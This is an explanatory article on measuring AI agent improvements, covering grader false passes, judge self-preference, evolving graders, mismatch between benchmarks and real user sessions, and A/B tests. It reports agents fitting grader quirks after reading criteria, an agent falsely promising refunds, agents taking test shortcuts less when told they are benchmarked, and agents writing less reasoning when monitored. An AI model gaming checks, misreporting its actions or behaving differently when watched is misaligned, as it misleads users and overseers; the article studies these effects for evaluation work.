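| Information used in the revision | Self-Refine | TraceEvo | SkillLearn | SkillRevise |
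|---|---|---|---|---|
| No grader feedback | 39.2% | 39.2% | 38.6% | 42.3% |
| Pass or fail | 37.3% | 40.4% | 40.4% | 42.8% |
| Reports on failed tests | 43.4% | 41.5% | 43.4% | 50.6% |
| Detailed diagnostics | 46.8% | 43.4% | 39.2% | 49.7% |
| Tool source code (VISE) | 49.9% | 52.5% | 51.0% | 51.4% |

The source code led to higher scores than any feedback from the grader. The comparison somewhat favors VISE, because it gave an extra stage of revision to skills that had already been through the version without feedback. The skills were also tested on the tasks they were written for. Still, the grader's errors can't have guided VISE's edits, so they are unlikely to explain its gains of 9 to 13 points over no feedback.

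### When the loop can read the marking scheme

A loop can fit a grader's errors much more closely if it can read the grading criteria. *Learning the Task or Learning the Verifier?* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on RoboDojo, a benchmark of tasks for a simulated two-armed robot. Programs check whether the robot succeeded, but in 20 of the 42 tasks their criteria don't match the instruction. In one task, the robot must press a blue button exactly twice between two groups of presses on a red one, but the instruction doesn't include this requirement.

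GPT-6 Astra wrote code to control the robot. After each batch of attempts, Claude Opus 5.5 revised a library of skills and notes for it. In one condition, Opus saw the attempts and whether each had succeeded. In the other, which Huang and colleagues call criteria exposure, Opus also read the criteria's code and saw partial scores. After five rounds, the researchers tested the libraries on 20 new layouts of each task.

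On nine tasks where the criteria matched the instruction, reading them made little difference: the robot succeeded in 80.6% of runs with exposure and 83.3% without. For 16 tasks with a mismatch, Huang and colleagues wrote new criteria that required only what the instruction asked for, and judged every run by both sets:

| What the model revising the library saw | Original criteria | Rewritten criteria |
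|---|---|---|
| Only success or failure | 27.8% | 47.2% |
| The original criteria as well | 51.6% | 45.0% |

Exposure appears to produce a gain of 24 points under the original criteria, but the same runs show no gain when graded by the rewritten ones. In the button task, the library written with exposure succeeded on all 20 layouts by the original criteria and on none by the rewritten ones.

If the rewritten criteria are taken as the truth, these real data show the same shift in *f* as the shop's example. The original criteria were the same in both arms. Without exposure, they passed only 2 of the 169 failed runs, so *f* was about 1%. With exposure, 144 runs succeeded and 176 failed, but the original criteria passed 165. Even if these included all 144 successes, at least 21 failures must also have passed, so *f* was at least 12%.

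Huang and colleagues also ran ten tasks with exposure to the rewritten criteria. The resulting libraries scored 65.0% by those criteria and 13.5% by the original ones. Part of that drop is unsurprising because the original criteria are mostly stricter. On ten new tasks, the notes written with exposure helped less than those written without it. The robot succeeded 71 times out of 200 with the notes written with exposure, 80 times with those written without it, and 65 times with no library. About a third of the notes written with exposure cited the criteria's code.

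The arm without exposure is evidence against the strongest version of the argument. One grader also guided the improvement and scored the result in that arm, yet 87 of the 89 runs it passed also met the rewritten criteria. The loop seems to have had little chance to learn the grader's quirks from verdicts alone. A developer is much closer to the exposed arm if they read the shop's rubric, see that it rewards a confirmation message and tell the agent always to send one.

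Huang and colleagues wrote the new criteria themselves, though they set the rules in advance and hand-checked every run whose verdict changed. The size of the effect is also uncertain because the 16 tasks differ so much. The 95% interval for how much the gap between the arms shrank is 5 to 54 points.

### An agent that ranks its own runs

Retrospective harness optimization, which Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Agents in the Dark*, proposed in June 2026, uses one model for almost everything. GPT-5.5 works on the tasks, diagnoses its own failures, edits the harness and chooses among the edits, without any correct answers or test results:

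1. It rates the difficulty of past tasks, and a program selects ten that are both hard and varied.
2. It attempts each of the ten three more times. It then looks for errors within each run and for disagreements between runs.
3. It writes three candidate harnesses from these diagnoses and runs each on the ten tasks.
4. It compares each new run with one from the old harness, and gives a score from −10 to 10. The candidate with the best average replaces the old harness if that average is above zero.

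On SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of long software tasks, the success rate rose from 59% to 78%. Pan and colleagues measured both rates on 100 held-out tasks with the benchmark's official tests, which check that the patch solves the problem and that everything else still works. The scoring did not use the agent's own preferences. The increase is also too large to be due to chance on 100 tasks.

The two smaller gains are weaker evidence. On Terminal-Bench 2, again with the official tests, success rose from 71% to 76% of 59 tasks, or about three more tasks. On GAIA-2, which simulates office work in an environment that keeps changing, it rose from 29% to 37% of 100 scenarios. GAIA-2's grader is partly a language model, for which Pan and colleagues used GPT-5.5, so this gain was the least independently measured of the three.

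The self-ranking contributed little. On SWE-Bench Pro, the three candidates averaged 79% on the held-out tasks and the chosen one scored 78%. On the other two benchmarks, the chosen candidate scored 2 or 3 points above the average. The diagnosis seems to have mattered much more, since SWE-Bench Pro success was 60% when the model edited the harness directly from the raw traces. A model can evidently find real faults in its own work even when it isn't very good at picking the best repair. Self-judgment doesn't always help, though. In the harness-evolution experiment, GPT-5.4's score fell when it had to assess its own work without tests.

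Independent tests can't rule out the fit gap. The new harness included notes on where the benchmark keeps its tools for the Go programming language and a warning to remove cache files from patches. These notes help on unseen tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, but some would be useless in another company's code.

Pan and colleagues used one model for every role so that a stronger judge couldn't have caused the gain. That makes sense for their research question, but a team that wants a reliable comparison has no reason to do the same. Without official tests, the team's only evidence of improvement would be the model's preference for its own edit.

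### Knowing which run is new

The ranking step has a separate weakness because the model sees both harnesses along with the runs, so it can tell which run came after the edit. It also always sees the candidate's run first, an order Pan and colleagues chose because the model had tended to prefer the later option in pilot tests. A fixed order treats all candidates alike, but any remaining preference for one position could still push a worthless edit's score above zero.

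Telling a judge who made a piece of work can change the score it gives, even when the quality is the same. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had language models judge selections in a task with no correct answer. When the judges didn't know who had made each selection, their preference for their own disappeared, and they scored their own slightly lower after adjustment for quality and each judge's severity. Labeling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labeling it as another's lowered it, whether or not the label was true.

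A grader could plausibly respond to the label "new version" as well as to "yours". Shared errors are a separate problem, because the shop's grader could still pass a false promise with the label hidden.

### Graders from the same family

A grader may also favour work by its own model or a related one. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had several models answer medical questions and rank all the answers. Every model ranked its own answer higher than the other judges ranked it. The apparent size of the bias depended on the measure. A judge called Terra ranked its own answer above 93.7% of its competitors, but scored it 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than other judges did.

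Detailed rubrics don't remove the effect. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a ratio that is above 1 when judges favour their own outputs. One proposed explanation is that judges simply prefer text they find highly predictable, but even among the most predictable outputs, the ratio was 1.48 on programming problems and 1.03 on health questions. On the programming problems, it reached 1.88 for outputs the judge recognized as its own.

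Some apparent self-preference is a failure to detect errors. A model that gets a hard question wrong will often fail to detect the error in its answer, and might equally accept the same mistake from another model. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore proposes comparing how often a judge prefers its own wrong answer with how often it prefers a wrong answer from a model of similar ability. Only the excess counts as self-preference. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) looks at families of models instead, with a design in which no judge scores its own output. It cites earlier findings that judges favour related models and even unrelated ones that behave similarly.

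Much of this bias should cancel in a before-and-after comparison. If the shop's agent and grader use the same model, the grader may score both versions too high. The bias becomes a problem if the new version uses a different model, or if the fix makes the agent write more like the grader. A fix written by the grader's own model could have that effect, but these experiments give only indirect evidence about this because they compare answers from different models.

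### A second grader for both versions

Teams have good reason to be reluctant to change graders. Suppose true success rises from 60% to 65%, which the old grader would score as 61% and 65%. If the team switches to a stricter grader, with an *f* of 2%, before the second test, that test's score is 62% and most of the measured gain disappears.

The solution is to grade both versions with the old grader and a second one. This gives a before-and-after comparison from each grader and continues the old series of scores. If the team has stored the traces and the final state of the database, it doesn't have to run the agents again. The second grader should come from a different model family, and whoever writes its rubric shouldn't have seen the fix. The second grader also can't help find faults or choose fixes, or it will have the same problem as the first.

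In *Insights Generator*, Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues (2026) compared systems that write reports on the faults in large collections of traces. The judge, Claude Opus 4.6, was also the model inside every system, so they repeated the whole evaluation with GPT-5.4 as the judge. The two judges' rankings had a correlation of 0.99 for reports on spreadsheet tasks, 0.95 for academic questions and 0.77 for long professional tasks. The researchers' own system came first on all three under the original judge.

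Such agreement makes family bias less of a concern, but both graders can still miss the same fault. If neither can see the shop's database, both may accept the same false promise. Disagreement is more informative. If one grader's scores show a gain of 8 points and the other's show none, the team should read the runs on which the graders differ.

An outside grader can judge a repair, but the agent that tries it out must be the one that will use it. In *Repairs for Whom?*, Liao and Liang (2026) took failed runs of a 7-billion-parameter model and looked for the best single action to change. On simulated household tasks, repairs chosen by how well a related 14-billion-parameter model continued from them raised the smaller model's success rate by 25 points less than repairs chosen by how well the smaller model itself continued. The larger model could recover from situations where the smaller one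 failed, so it was a poor guide to which repairs would help the smaller one. On τ²-bench, where there was less to gain from choosing well, the difference was only 3 points.

### Blinding and random order

To blind a grader, the team removes everything that could reveal which version produced a run: version numbers, dates, file names and the system prompt, which contains the new instruction. It then gives each run a random code and mixes the two versions together, so that any drift in the grader's standards affects both. If the grader compares runs in pairs, it should see each pair in both orders, as in Manglik and colleagues' tournament, or at least in a random order.

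Blinding will sometimes be incomplete. If the new agent repeats the order details in every conversation, the grader can easily group the runs by agent. It still can't identify which group the team hopes will win, unless the rubric or the prompt reveals that.

### Measuring the errors in each version

People can estimate *s* and *f* by labelling a random sample of runs from each version without seeing the grader's verdicts. The false-pass rate is then the share of runs labelled as failures that the grader passed. With both rates, the team can solve the model for the true success rate:

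$$p = \frac{m - f}{s - f}$$

For the shop's new agent, this gives (0.69 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30) = 60%, which correctly shows no improvement. The team needs to estimate the error rates separately for each version. If it measured them only on the old agent and used *f* = 10% for both, the new agent's corrected success rate would be 69.4%, and the correction would increase the false gain from 8 points to 9.4.

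Good estimates take a lot of labels. In 100 runs of each version, about 40 would fail, and the estimated rise in *f* would be 20 points, give or take 17. The team can start with less labeling by reading the tasks whose verdict changed, because only they contribute to the measured gain. In the shop's example, this would quickly turn up conversations that newly passed without a refund in the database. Reading some tasks that passed both times would also help, since a real success that became a false promise would be among them.

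Human labellers also need access to the facts. Someone who reads only the conversation can be misled by a confident message, as the model was, and so can the customer who rates it.

### Checking what actually happened

For the refund problem, the most useful second grader is a script that checks the database for a refund of the right amount. It would almost never pass an agent that falsely promised a refund. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) uses only deterministic checks like this one. They compare numbers in the agent's output with a reference solution, or score the agent's predictions against outcomes it never saw. *Harness Evolution as Learning* (2026) applies the same idea to users' preferences, with executable rules that examine the agent's actions and the resulting state of the applications.

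Scripts have systematic errors too. RoboDojo's criteria were programs that checked what the robot had done, and nearly half of its tasks had a mismatch. In *Veritas* (2026), models write such checks and are told to test only the results that the task requires, because otherwise a solution that is "correct but written differently" will fail. The agent also must not have access to the checks. In Pan and colleagues' Terminal-Bench runs, the only safeguard was an instruction not to read the tests and solutions. Pan and colleagues saw no sign that the agent had read them, but acknowledge that an agent could have.

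A database doesn't record how empathetic or clear the agent was, so the shop will still need a model or a person to judge that. It makes sense to report these scores separately from whether the refund arrived. A change that improves the scores without changing how often refunds arrive may still be worth having, provided the agent isn't just making more false promises.

### Graders that change along with the agent

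*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that improves agents and their graders together. Iacob and colleagues explain in an accompanying article that with a fixed test, all the strong candidates eventually look about the same, so the search can't choose among them. But if the test can change freely, a higher score no longer means a better agent.

Their compromise divides the search into periods. During each one, a frozen grader scores every agent while the program tests possible replacements for the grader on an anchor, a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as papers that human reviewers accepted or rejected. The program replaces the grader only if a candidate does better on the anchor by a cautious estimate. It then deletes every score that the old grader influenced, because those scores aren't comparable with the new ones. If scores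 on the anchor are accurate to within η, choosing the highest-scoring grader can lower true accuracy on the anchor by at most 2η.

In programming, the evolving grader reviewed patches and helped the search find a better agent. The benchmark's own tests remained available, and fixed tests measured the improvement. On held-out tasks from DeepSWE, a set of long software tasks, the agent from this search passed 82.1%, compared with 75.0% for an agent from a similar search without the evolving grader.

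Scientific papers have no such tests. Iacob and colleagues had a panel of four automated reviewers judge papers by AI writers. The average acceptance rate was 21.8% for the writer from the ordinary search and 38.8% for the writer from the new search at similar cost. One of the four reviewers came from the new search itself. Without it, the averages are 25.7% and 42.0%, so its inclusion doesn't explain the gain. But the four reviewers' acceptance rates for the same writer ranged from 1% to 64%, and no human reviewer saw any of the papers. The new writer is better at satisfying automated reviewers, but its papers may or may not be better.

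In proof writing, the choice of graders changes which system scores higher. With the evolved grader on the panel, the best prover from the new search averages 4.33 points out of 7, and a hand-built system averages 4.07. Without that grader, the prover averages 4.03 and the hand-built system 4.08. Both differences are smaller than the standard error of about 0.4, so the two systems are best treated as equal.

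Evolution can also correct a known bias. A reviewer from the ordinary search had accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues collected AI-written papers that earlier reviewers in their search had accepted, and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted human and AI papers at similar rates and agreed with the human decisions 80% of the time. Similar rates are right only if the AI papers are as good as the human ones, which can't be determined from the anchor.

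Other systems change their graders with less protection for the comparison, or train them on very few reference items. In *Verifier-Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks* (2026), one run adopted a new grader at task 128, with two more criteria and a different way of combining them, and used it up to task 500, so average scores from before and after the change measure different things. In *Who Grades the Grader?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) train an evolving grader to agree with ten reference items, then audit it on separate held-out items. The audit is essential because a grader that agreed with nine of the ten could have a true agreement rate anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%.

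A team can safely let its grader evolve during the search if it doesn't use that grader's scores for the before-and-after comparison. To make that comparison, it can keep the old agent and score both versions at the end with a grader it chose in advance.

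## How organic user sessions differ from a fixed batch

Even a flawless grader would not remove the usage gap between test tasks and real use. The size of that gap depends on how much the team's tasks differ from the sessions users start themselves.

### What counts as organic

Suppose a customer writes to a shop's AI agent, "jacket is wrong, please sort". Her session is organic because she started it for her own purposes. She wants the right jacket, she decides what to write next after reading the agent's reply, and any refund goes to her own bank account. The session is still organic if the shop randomly assigned her a new version of the agent. If an employee sends the same message to see how the agent responds, the session is a test, even on the live website.

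The shop could make three other things out of her conversation, and people may loosely call any of them real data:

- **A benchmark task drawn from real data.** The team restores the order database to its earlier state, keeps or tidies the request, and writes a check for the right outcome. *SWE-Together* (2026) does this for programming, with 109 tasks rebuilt from recorded sessions. Each task keeps the developer's first message and adds rules for when to give each piece of later feedback.
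- **A logged session run again.** The team keeps the opening of the recorded conversation and lets a different agent continue from there. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* uses production conversations in this way. The request is authentic, but the customer's later messages were replies to the old agent and may make no sense after a different answer.
- **A simulated user.** A language model plays the customer. In *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), a set of 75 programming tasks, the simulated developer starts with an incomplete request, reviews the agent's plan, inspects its files and gradually reveals more requirements. It can respond to anything the agent does, but its responses are a model's guess at what a person would do.

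### What users ask for

The most detailed comparison of real requests with a benchmark comes from JetBrains, a company that makes programming tools. For *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (2026), Slinko, Golubev and Titov collected 4,782 sessions in which software engineers used a coding agent in their everyday work. They used a language model to sort the roughly 14,000 user messages into 16 types, then compared the messages with the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, which come from issues (reports of bugs and missing features in software projects).

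| Type of request | SWE-Bench Pro tasks | Messages in JetBrains sessions |
|---|---|---|
| New features | 54.7% | 18.9% |
| Bug fixes | 39.1% | 25.9% |
| Everything else | 6.2% | 55.2% |

"Everything else" includes planning, reviewing code, tidying it up and running commands. In the longer sessions, 9.7% of messages were general programming questions and another 6.1% were questions about how the project's own code works. A benchmark built from issues would contain almost no such requests, because an issue describes a change that somebody wants.

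The labels are approximate. When three models classified the same 100 sessions, they agreed on 76.1% of labels on average, and there are no human labels to check them against. Small differences between types are therefore unreliable, but this much disagreement could hardly explain a drop from 94% to 45% in the combined share of features and fixes. The study covers only what users wrote, so it doesn't measure how often the agent succeeded.

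### Vague wording

An issue usually states the goal, context and constraints in one polished message. Users often write less. The first message in a JetBrains session averaged 30.7 words, and later ones averaged 16 to 19. A short later message, such as "same for the other one", may make no sense as a separate task because it depends on earlier messages.

*UserSWE* (2026) measured how developers open a session with a commercial coding assistant. Of 13,530 sessions that changed code, 53% began with a clear symptom but no view of its cause. In these sessions, the agent has to diagnose the problem before it can fix anything. A harness edit that helps only when the user has named the faulty file would look better on detailed issues than on these requests.

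Benchmarks that add vague or demanding users can exaggerate how much harder such users make a task. *PersonaCodeBench* (2026) adapts existing coding tasks by adding a simulated user with a background, preferences and requirements that emerge over time. It looks for tasks that a reference agent, GPT-6 Luna, passes in the original form and fails in the adapted one. This is a sensible way to find hard cases, but the agent will have failed some of them by chance, and the selection leaves out tasks where the simulated user made no difference. The drop in score therefore can't be used to estimate how real users affect an agent's performance.

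### Several messages and changes of aim

Of the JetBrains sessions, 50.9% had a single user message, 33% had at least three, and about 10% had eight or more. Slinko and colleagues study the sessions with at least three messages because they are interested in interactive use. In these sessions, users moved between types of request. A developer might ask for a feature, ask how some existing code behaves, plan the next step, and then request a review.

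An agent can succeed considerably less often when it moves between unfinished tasks. *Switch-SWE* (2026) compared matched sessions in which a coding agent either worked on one task without interruption or also worked on four other unfinished tasks from the same project. Averaged over seven agents, the success rate on the main task was 11.5 percentage points lower when the other tasks were mixed in. A fixed batch of separate tasks would not reveal this weakness or show whether a change had fixed it.

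### State that builds up

Each run on a fixed batch starts from the same clean state, but an organic session starts from the state left by earlier events. For example, a customer may have a half-finished return from last week and a voucher that expired yesterday, and the agent's memory may still list her old address as current.

Some fixes act mainly through this accumulated state. Suppose the shop's team tells the agent to save a note after every conversation. On a batch that resets the memory each time, the instruction only makes the agent a little slower. In real use, it may help for the first month, then do harm as old notes contradict new orders. A test could include a memory with a year of notes, but somebody has to think of it and decide what the notes contain.

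### Users who adapt

Users adapt to an agent within a session by correcting it, rephrasing their requests or giving up. Over weeks, they also learn which tasks it handles well, so they may give a better agent harder work.

This can make the overall success rate fall after a real improvement. Suppose 80% of requests are easy, with a 70% success rate, and 20% are hard, with a 20% success rate. The agent succeeds 60% of the time. A fix adds 10 points on both kinds, and users respond by bringing more hard requests, until they make up half of the total. The success rate is now 55%, although the agent is better at both kinds. A fixed batch would show the 10-point gain on each kind, but it couldn't show that users had begun to trust the agent with harder requests.

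### No answer key

A batch task comes with a definition of success, but for an organic session somebody has to work out what the user wanted and whether they got it. If a customer stops replying after the agent explains the return policy, she may be satisfied or may have gone to her bank to dispute the charge.

Many recorded sessions can't be turned into gradable tasks. According to *SWE-Together*, they may lack a project state that can be restored, an identifiable goal or an observable outcome. The benchmark keeps only sessions that have all three, which makes grading possible but favours requests that end in a concrete change to the code. It leaves out sessions where the user wanted an explanation or abandoned the attempt. Slinko and colleagues would like to add planning and code review to a benchmark, but they also face a grading problem, because it is unclear how to check such replies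 automatically.

### Four collections, four mixes

A team without its own usage data might use a public collection instead. To test this, Slinko and colleagues applied the same classifier to 1,000 sessions from each of three public collections. One was *SWE-chat* (2026), which records sessions of open-source developers who opt in. By September 2026, it held more than 229,000 user prompts from over 700 software projects.

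| Collection | Source | Sessions with at least three user messages | Character of these sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| JetBrains | Users of its programming software | 33% | Mostly bug fixes, features and questions |
| SpecStory | Public exports from programming software | 52% | Closest to JetBrains, with more planning |
| DataClaw | Sessions shared by a community of users | 59% | Running commands, short instructions |
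| SWE-chat | Open-source developers who opt in | 70% | Running commands and planning |

Slinko and colleagues conclude that no single distribution of requests is realistic for all users. Benchmark designers should state which users a benchmark represents and match its requests to measurements of those users. The four collections differ in their products, their users and how they were gathered, so the comparison can't show which of these matters most. People who publish their sessions may also choose the longer or more interesting ones. Whatever causes the differences, the conclusion holds for a team choosing test tasks, because a mix borrowed from another product could be badly wrong for its own.

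The definition of the target also includes which sessions are counted. Slinko and colleagues counted only sessions with three or more messages. If they had counted every session, single requests would have made up half of their target. They recommend stating the population, product, filter and dates, because usage changes with products and models. Teams need only the users' messages, which limits the intrusion on privacy. A team without usage data can start from the closest public collection if it discloses the substitution.

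### Giving a benchmark task more turns

Slinko and colleagues also offer a way to make existing tasks more like a chosen group of sessions without losing their tests. Their method, SWE-TaskFlow, changes the conversation and leaves the code, the requested change and the final tests as they were. It has two main operations:

1. A language model splits one issue into three messages, which the agent receives in order. The messages must keep every original requirement, add none, and each give the agent something it can act on.
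2. Another step inserts questions about how the project's code behaves. Each question has a hidden reference answer, and a script must demonstrate that the code contains the evidence for it.

A score measures how closely the result matches the target sessions. It compares three distributions: the number of messages per session (*L*), the types of request (*T*) and the transitions from one type to the next (*R*). Each similarity *S* is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure that is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The score is their geometric mean:

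$$\text{TFAS} = 100\,(S_L \, S_T \, S_R)^{1/3}$$

The original one-message tasks score 0 against the long JetBrains sessions, because none has the right length. Splitting them raises the score to 59.6, and adding questions raises it to 77.8. In a smaller test of 64 tasks against SWE-chat, splitting instead lowered the similarity in session length from 37.0% to 25.4%.

The pilot used 700 of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks. Four models, all in the same simple harness, attempted each task three times as a single message and three times as a sequence of steps. Receiving the task in steps roughly doubled the cost. Success rates rose for some models and fell for others, mostly by no more than they varied between identical runs. The added questions raised the cost moderately more, again with no stable effect on success. In a separate test, moving the questions to the beginning, the end or random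 positions had no consistent effect either.

The pilot has no significance tests, so it can't rule out small effects on success. But with 700 tasks and three runs each, it would probably have detected a large effect common to all four models. Slinko and colleagues cite earlier experiments on shorter programming problems in which revealing a task gradually did change scores consistently, so the result may depend on the tasks or the models.

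Realistic users may still affect success. The pilot's three messages together contain everything in the original issue, so nothing stays vague. They are also fixed in advance, so the second message arrives whatever the agent did with the first. Fixing the messages allows an exact paired comparison of two agents, but leaves out corrections, misunderstandings and changes of mind. The pilot also didn't mix in other unfinished tasks, which is what caused the drop in Switch-SWE.

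The doubled cost matters for judging a fix. Suppose a team tells its agent to reread the whole project before acting on any message. The agent does this once on a one-message task but may do it eight times in an eight-message session, so a fix that added little cost on the batch could add much more for the users who rely on the agent most.

### Reweighting the batch

A team that knows its own mix of requests can correct part of the mismatch with arithmetic. Suppose a company changes its coding assistant. The fix adds 10 points to the success rate on debugging, does nothing for new features and costs 2 points on questions. The fixed batch is half debugging and half new features, but most users ask questions:

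| Type of request | Effect of the fix | Share of batch | Share of traffic | Contribution in batch | Contribution in traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging | +10 | 50% | 20% | +5 | +2.0 |
| New features | 0 | 50% | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Questions | −2 | 0% | 60% | 0 | −1.2 |
| Total | | | | **+5** | **+0.8** |

The estimate for real traffic is a weighted average:

$$\hat L = \sum_t w_t\, d_t$$

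Here *w* is the share of traffic of type *t*, *d* is the gain measured on that type, and the shares add up to 1. The estimate is sensitive to the shares. If 5% of traffic that the company labelled as questions was really debugging, the estimate would rise from 0.8 to 1.4 points. The fix does harm overall once questions are more than five times as common as debugging.

The company also has to decide whether to calculate the shares by message or by session. A session with eight messages counts eight times in the first case and once in the second. For the online shop, where a customer has one problem per conversation, counting sessions makes more sense. For a coding assistant whose users change goals partway through a session, it may be better to grade and count each request separately.

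Reweighting makes an estimate less precise when a task type that is common in real traffic is rare in the batch. Suppose a batch of 200 tasks has 95 on debugging, 95 on new features and 10 questions, and results vary as much as in the shop's paired comparison. Giving the questions a weight of 60%, to match their share of traffic, widens the 95% interval from ±5.4 points to about ±15. If the batch instead had 40 debugging tasks, 40 new features and 120 questions, it would already match the traffic, and the interval would be ±5.4 points.

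You can't calculate a gain for a type that the batch lacks. In the example, the company would have no figure for questions, and if it rescaled the other two shares to add up to 100%, it would get 50% each and the same misleading +5. It can at least calculate a range. Debugging and features contribute 2 points, so if the effect on questions could be anything from −10 to +10, the overall gain is between −4 and +8. Slinko and colleagues advise reporting a type as uncovered if nobody can check it, instead of filling the gap with unverifiable replies.

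The formula also assumes that the fix works as well on real requests of a type as on the batch's tasks of that type. Suppose the gain is 10 points on debugging requests that explain the cause but only 2 on those that describe a symptom. If real debugging requests are split evenly, the average gain on debugging is 6 points, and the overall estimate is 1.2 − 1.2 = 0. The company could divide debugging into two types, but it would need enough tasks of each, and it could still miss differences it hadn't thought to label.

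Rare but severe failures also barely change an average. A task type that makes up 1% of traffic can lower the overall score by at most one point, even if the new agent deletes the user's files every time. Slinko and colleagues therefore recommend testing destructive commands and security reviews separately, whatever their share of traffic.

### When the agent recognizes a test

Even a batch that matches real traffic perfectly could give misleading results if the agent behaves differently in tests. A customer called Test User with order number 12345 is an obvious sign of a test, and a model may notice much subtler ones. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) uses "evaluation awareness" for the ability to recognize a test and "evaluation invariance" for behaving the same way regardless of that awareness.

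The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests leading models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes how several properties that let people follow what agents are doing are weakening. In 96% of runs in one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. The same report describes an OpenAI finding that agents write much less reasoning when told they are being monitored. That could affect diagnosis as well as scores, because developers often look for the cause of a fault in that reasoning.

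An agent that considers whether it is being tested doesn't necessarily act differently. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models in safety evaluations and in similar situations from real use. The agents were doing long tasks that involved a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six succeeded less often in the evaluations, so the tests made the agents look worse than they were. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation had no significant effect. Telling it what the evaluation measured raised the success rate substantially if the description was correct and lowered it if the description was wrong.

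One recent model did cheat much less when told it was in a benchmark. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed Claude Fable 5.2 in a test environment designed to tempt it into cheating. The model took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line explaining that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for the earlier Fable 5.1 (57% without it, 53% with it). peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers only one environment. The result may be compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's, because a line about measuring behaviour gives the model a hint about the objective.

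Whether an agent suspects a test matters most for fixes to its choices, such as whether it takes shortcuts, respects restrictions, admits failure or asks before spending money. In peralice's environment, a fix that stopped every shortcut would show a gain of 34 points without the label and only 7 with it. If the shop's old agent is already careful with customers who look artificial, the batch will understate the benefit of an instruction never to promise a refund the agent hasn't issued. Suspicion should matter much less for a fix that supplies missing information or repairs a tool. An agent with the wrong return window for headphones will give the wrong answer whether or not it suspects a test.

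If recognizing a test affects both versions of the agent equally, it doesn't change the measured gain. But a fix can make the effect unequal, for example if a new instruction about audits makes the tasks look more like a test. To check for this, the team can run both versions with and without a line announcing a benchmark and see whether the measured gain changes. A stable gain is only mildly reassuring, because the line adds little if the model already suspects a test in nearly every run.

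Organic sessions reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* observes that agents also say they suspect a test during real use, for instance when a tool returns an error or a file has changed since they last read it.

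## Measuring a fix on live users

A team that measures a fix in real user sessions doesn't have to guess how well its test tasks represent them. The easiest way is to compare the weeks before and after the release. Suppose the shop adds its return-window instruction in early January, and the share of customers whose problem the agent solves rises from 60% to 64%. In December many customers asked about late parcels, which the agent can do little about, but in January few do. The holidays have also brought in new customers, the provider has updated the model, and another team has released a better order search. Any of these changes could have raised the score by 4 points, or hidden a decline that the fix caused.

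In *SWE-chat*, the public collection of coding sessions, agents' measured coding efficiency rose from 44.3% in the April 2026 release to 59.4% in the September release. Over the same period, the number of projects grew from 205 to 707, and the share of sessions from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, fell from 85% to 68.8%. The agents may well have improved, but the later figure also comes from different developers using a different mix of products.

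Other releases complicate the measurement even over a few days. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, counts 92 changes to Claude Code in October 2025. That month, OpenAI investigated complaints about its own coding agent, Codex. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the engineers removed more than 60 feature flags, switches that turn a change on or off, to reduce the number of possible causes. Users had also been connecting more external tools, and more sessions were using compaction, in which the model summarizes a long conversation to free up space.

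### Assigning users at random

In an A/B test, the team randomly assigns either users or single sessions to two groups, one with the fix and one without. The holidays, the model update and the new order search affect both groups about equally, so a difference between the groups must come from the fix or from chance.

In *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) compared versions of OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, in a study of more than 36,000 sessions from 15,000 users. They assigned a version to each conversation, so the same person could get different versions in different conversations. A conversation kept its version if the user came back to it later.

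Assigning each conversation to a version separately lets one version affect the other's results. If the shop's new agent saves better notes about a customer, the old agent may read them in her next session. She may also learn from the new agent to give her order number at the start, and then do so with the old one. Both effects make the versions look more alike than they are.

Assigning users to versions avoids most of this. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) describes a trial of AI sales agents on 100 websites with 14.8 million visitors. A fixed formula used each visitor's identifier to assign a version, so people who returned during the five months got the same one. Tannenbaum's company makes one of the agents, so the sales results need independent confirmation, but a team could still copy parts of the design. Before the trial, the sites ran an A/A test, which treats both groups identically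 to check that the assignment and measurements work. It passed on 98 of the 100 sites. The main analysis counted everyone assigned to a version, including people who never opened the chat. Counting only those who used the chat could be misleading, because a pushier greeting changes which visitors open it.

When colleagues share an account with a common memory, the team should assign whole accounts rather than individual users. Assigning by user or account takes more data than assigning each session separately, because results from the same user or account are correlated. For example, if every user has three sessions and the results within a user have a correlation of 0.2, the test needs 1 + (3 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.4 times as many sessions.

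### How many sessions, and when to stop

On a fixed batch, both agents can attempt the same task. A live customer brings her problem to only one of them, so the comparison is unpaired. To detect a change of *d* in a success rate of *p* four times in five, at the 5% significance level, each version needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

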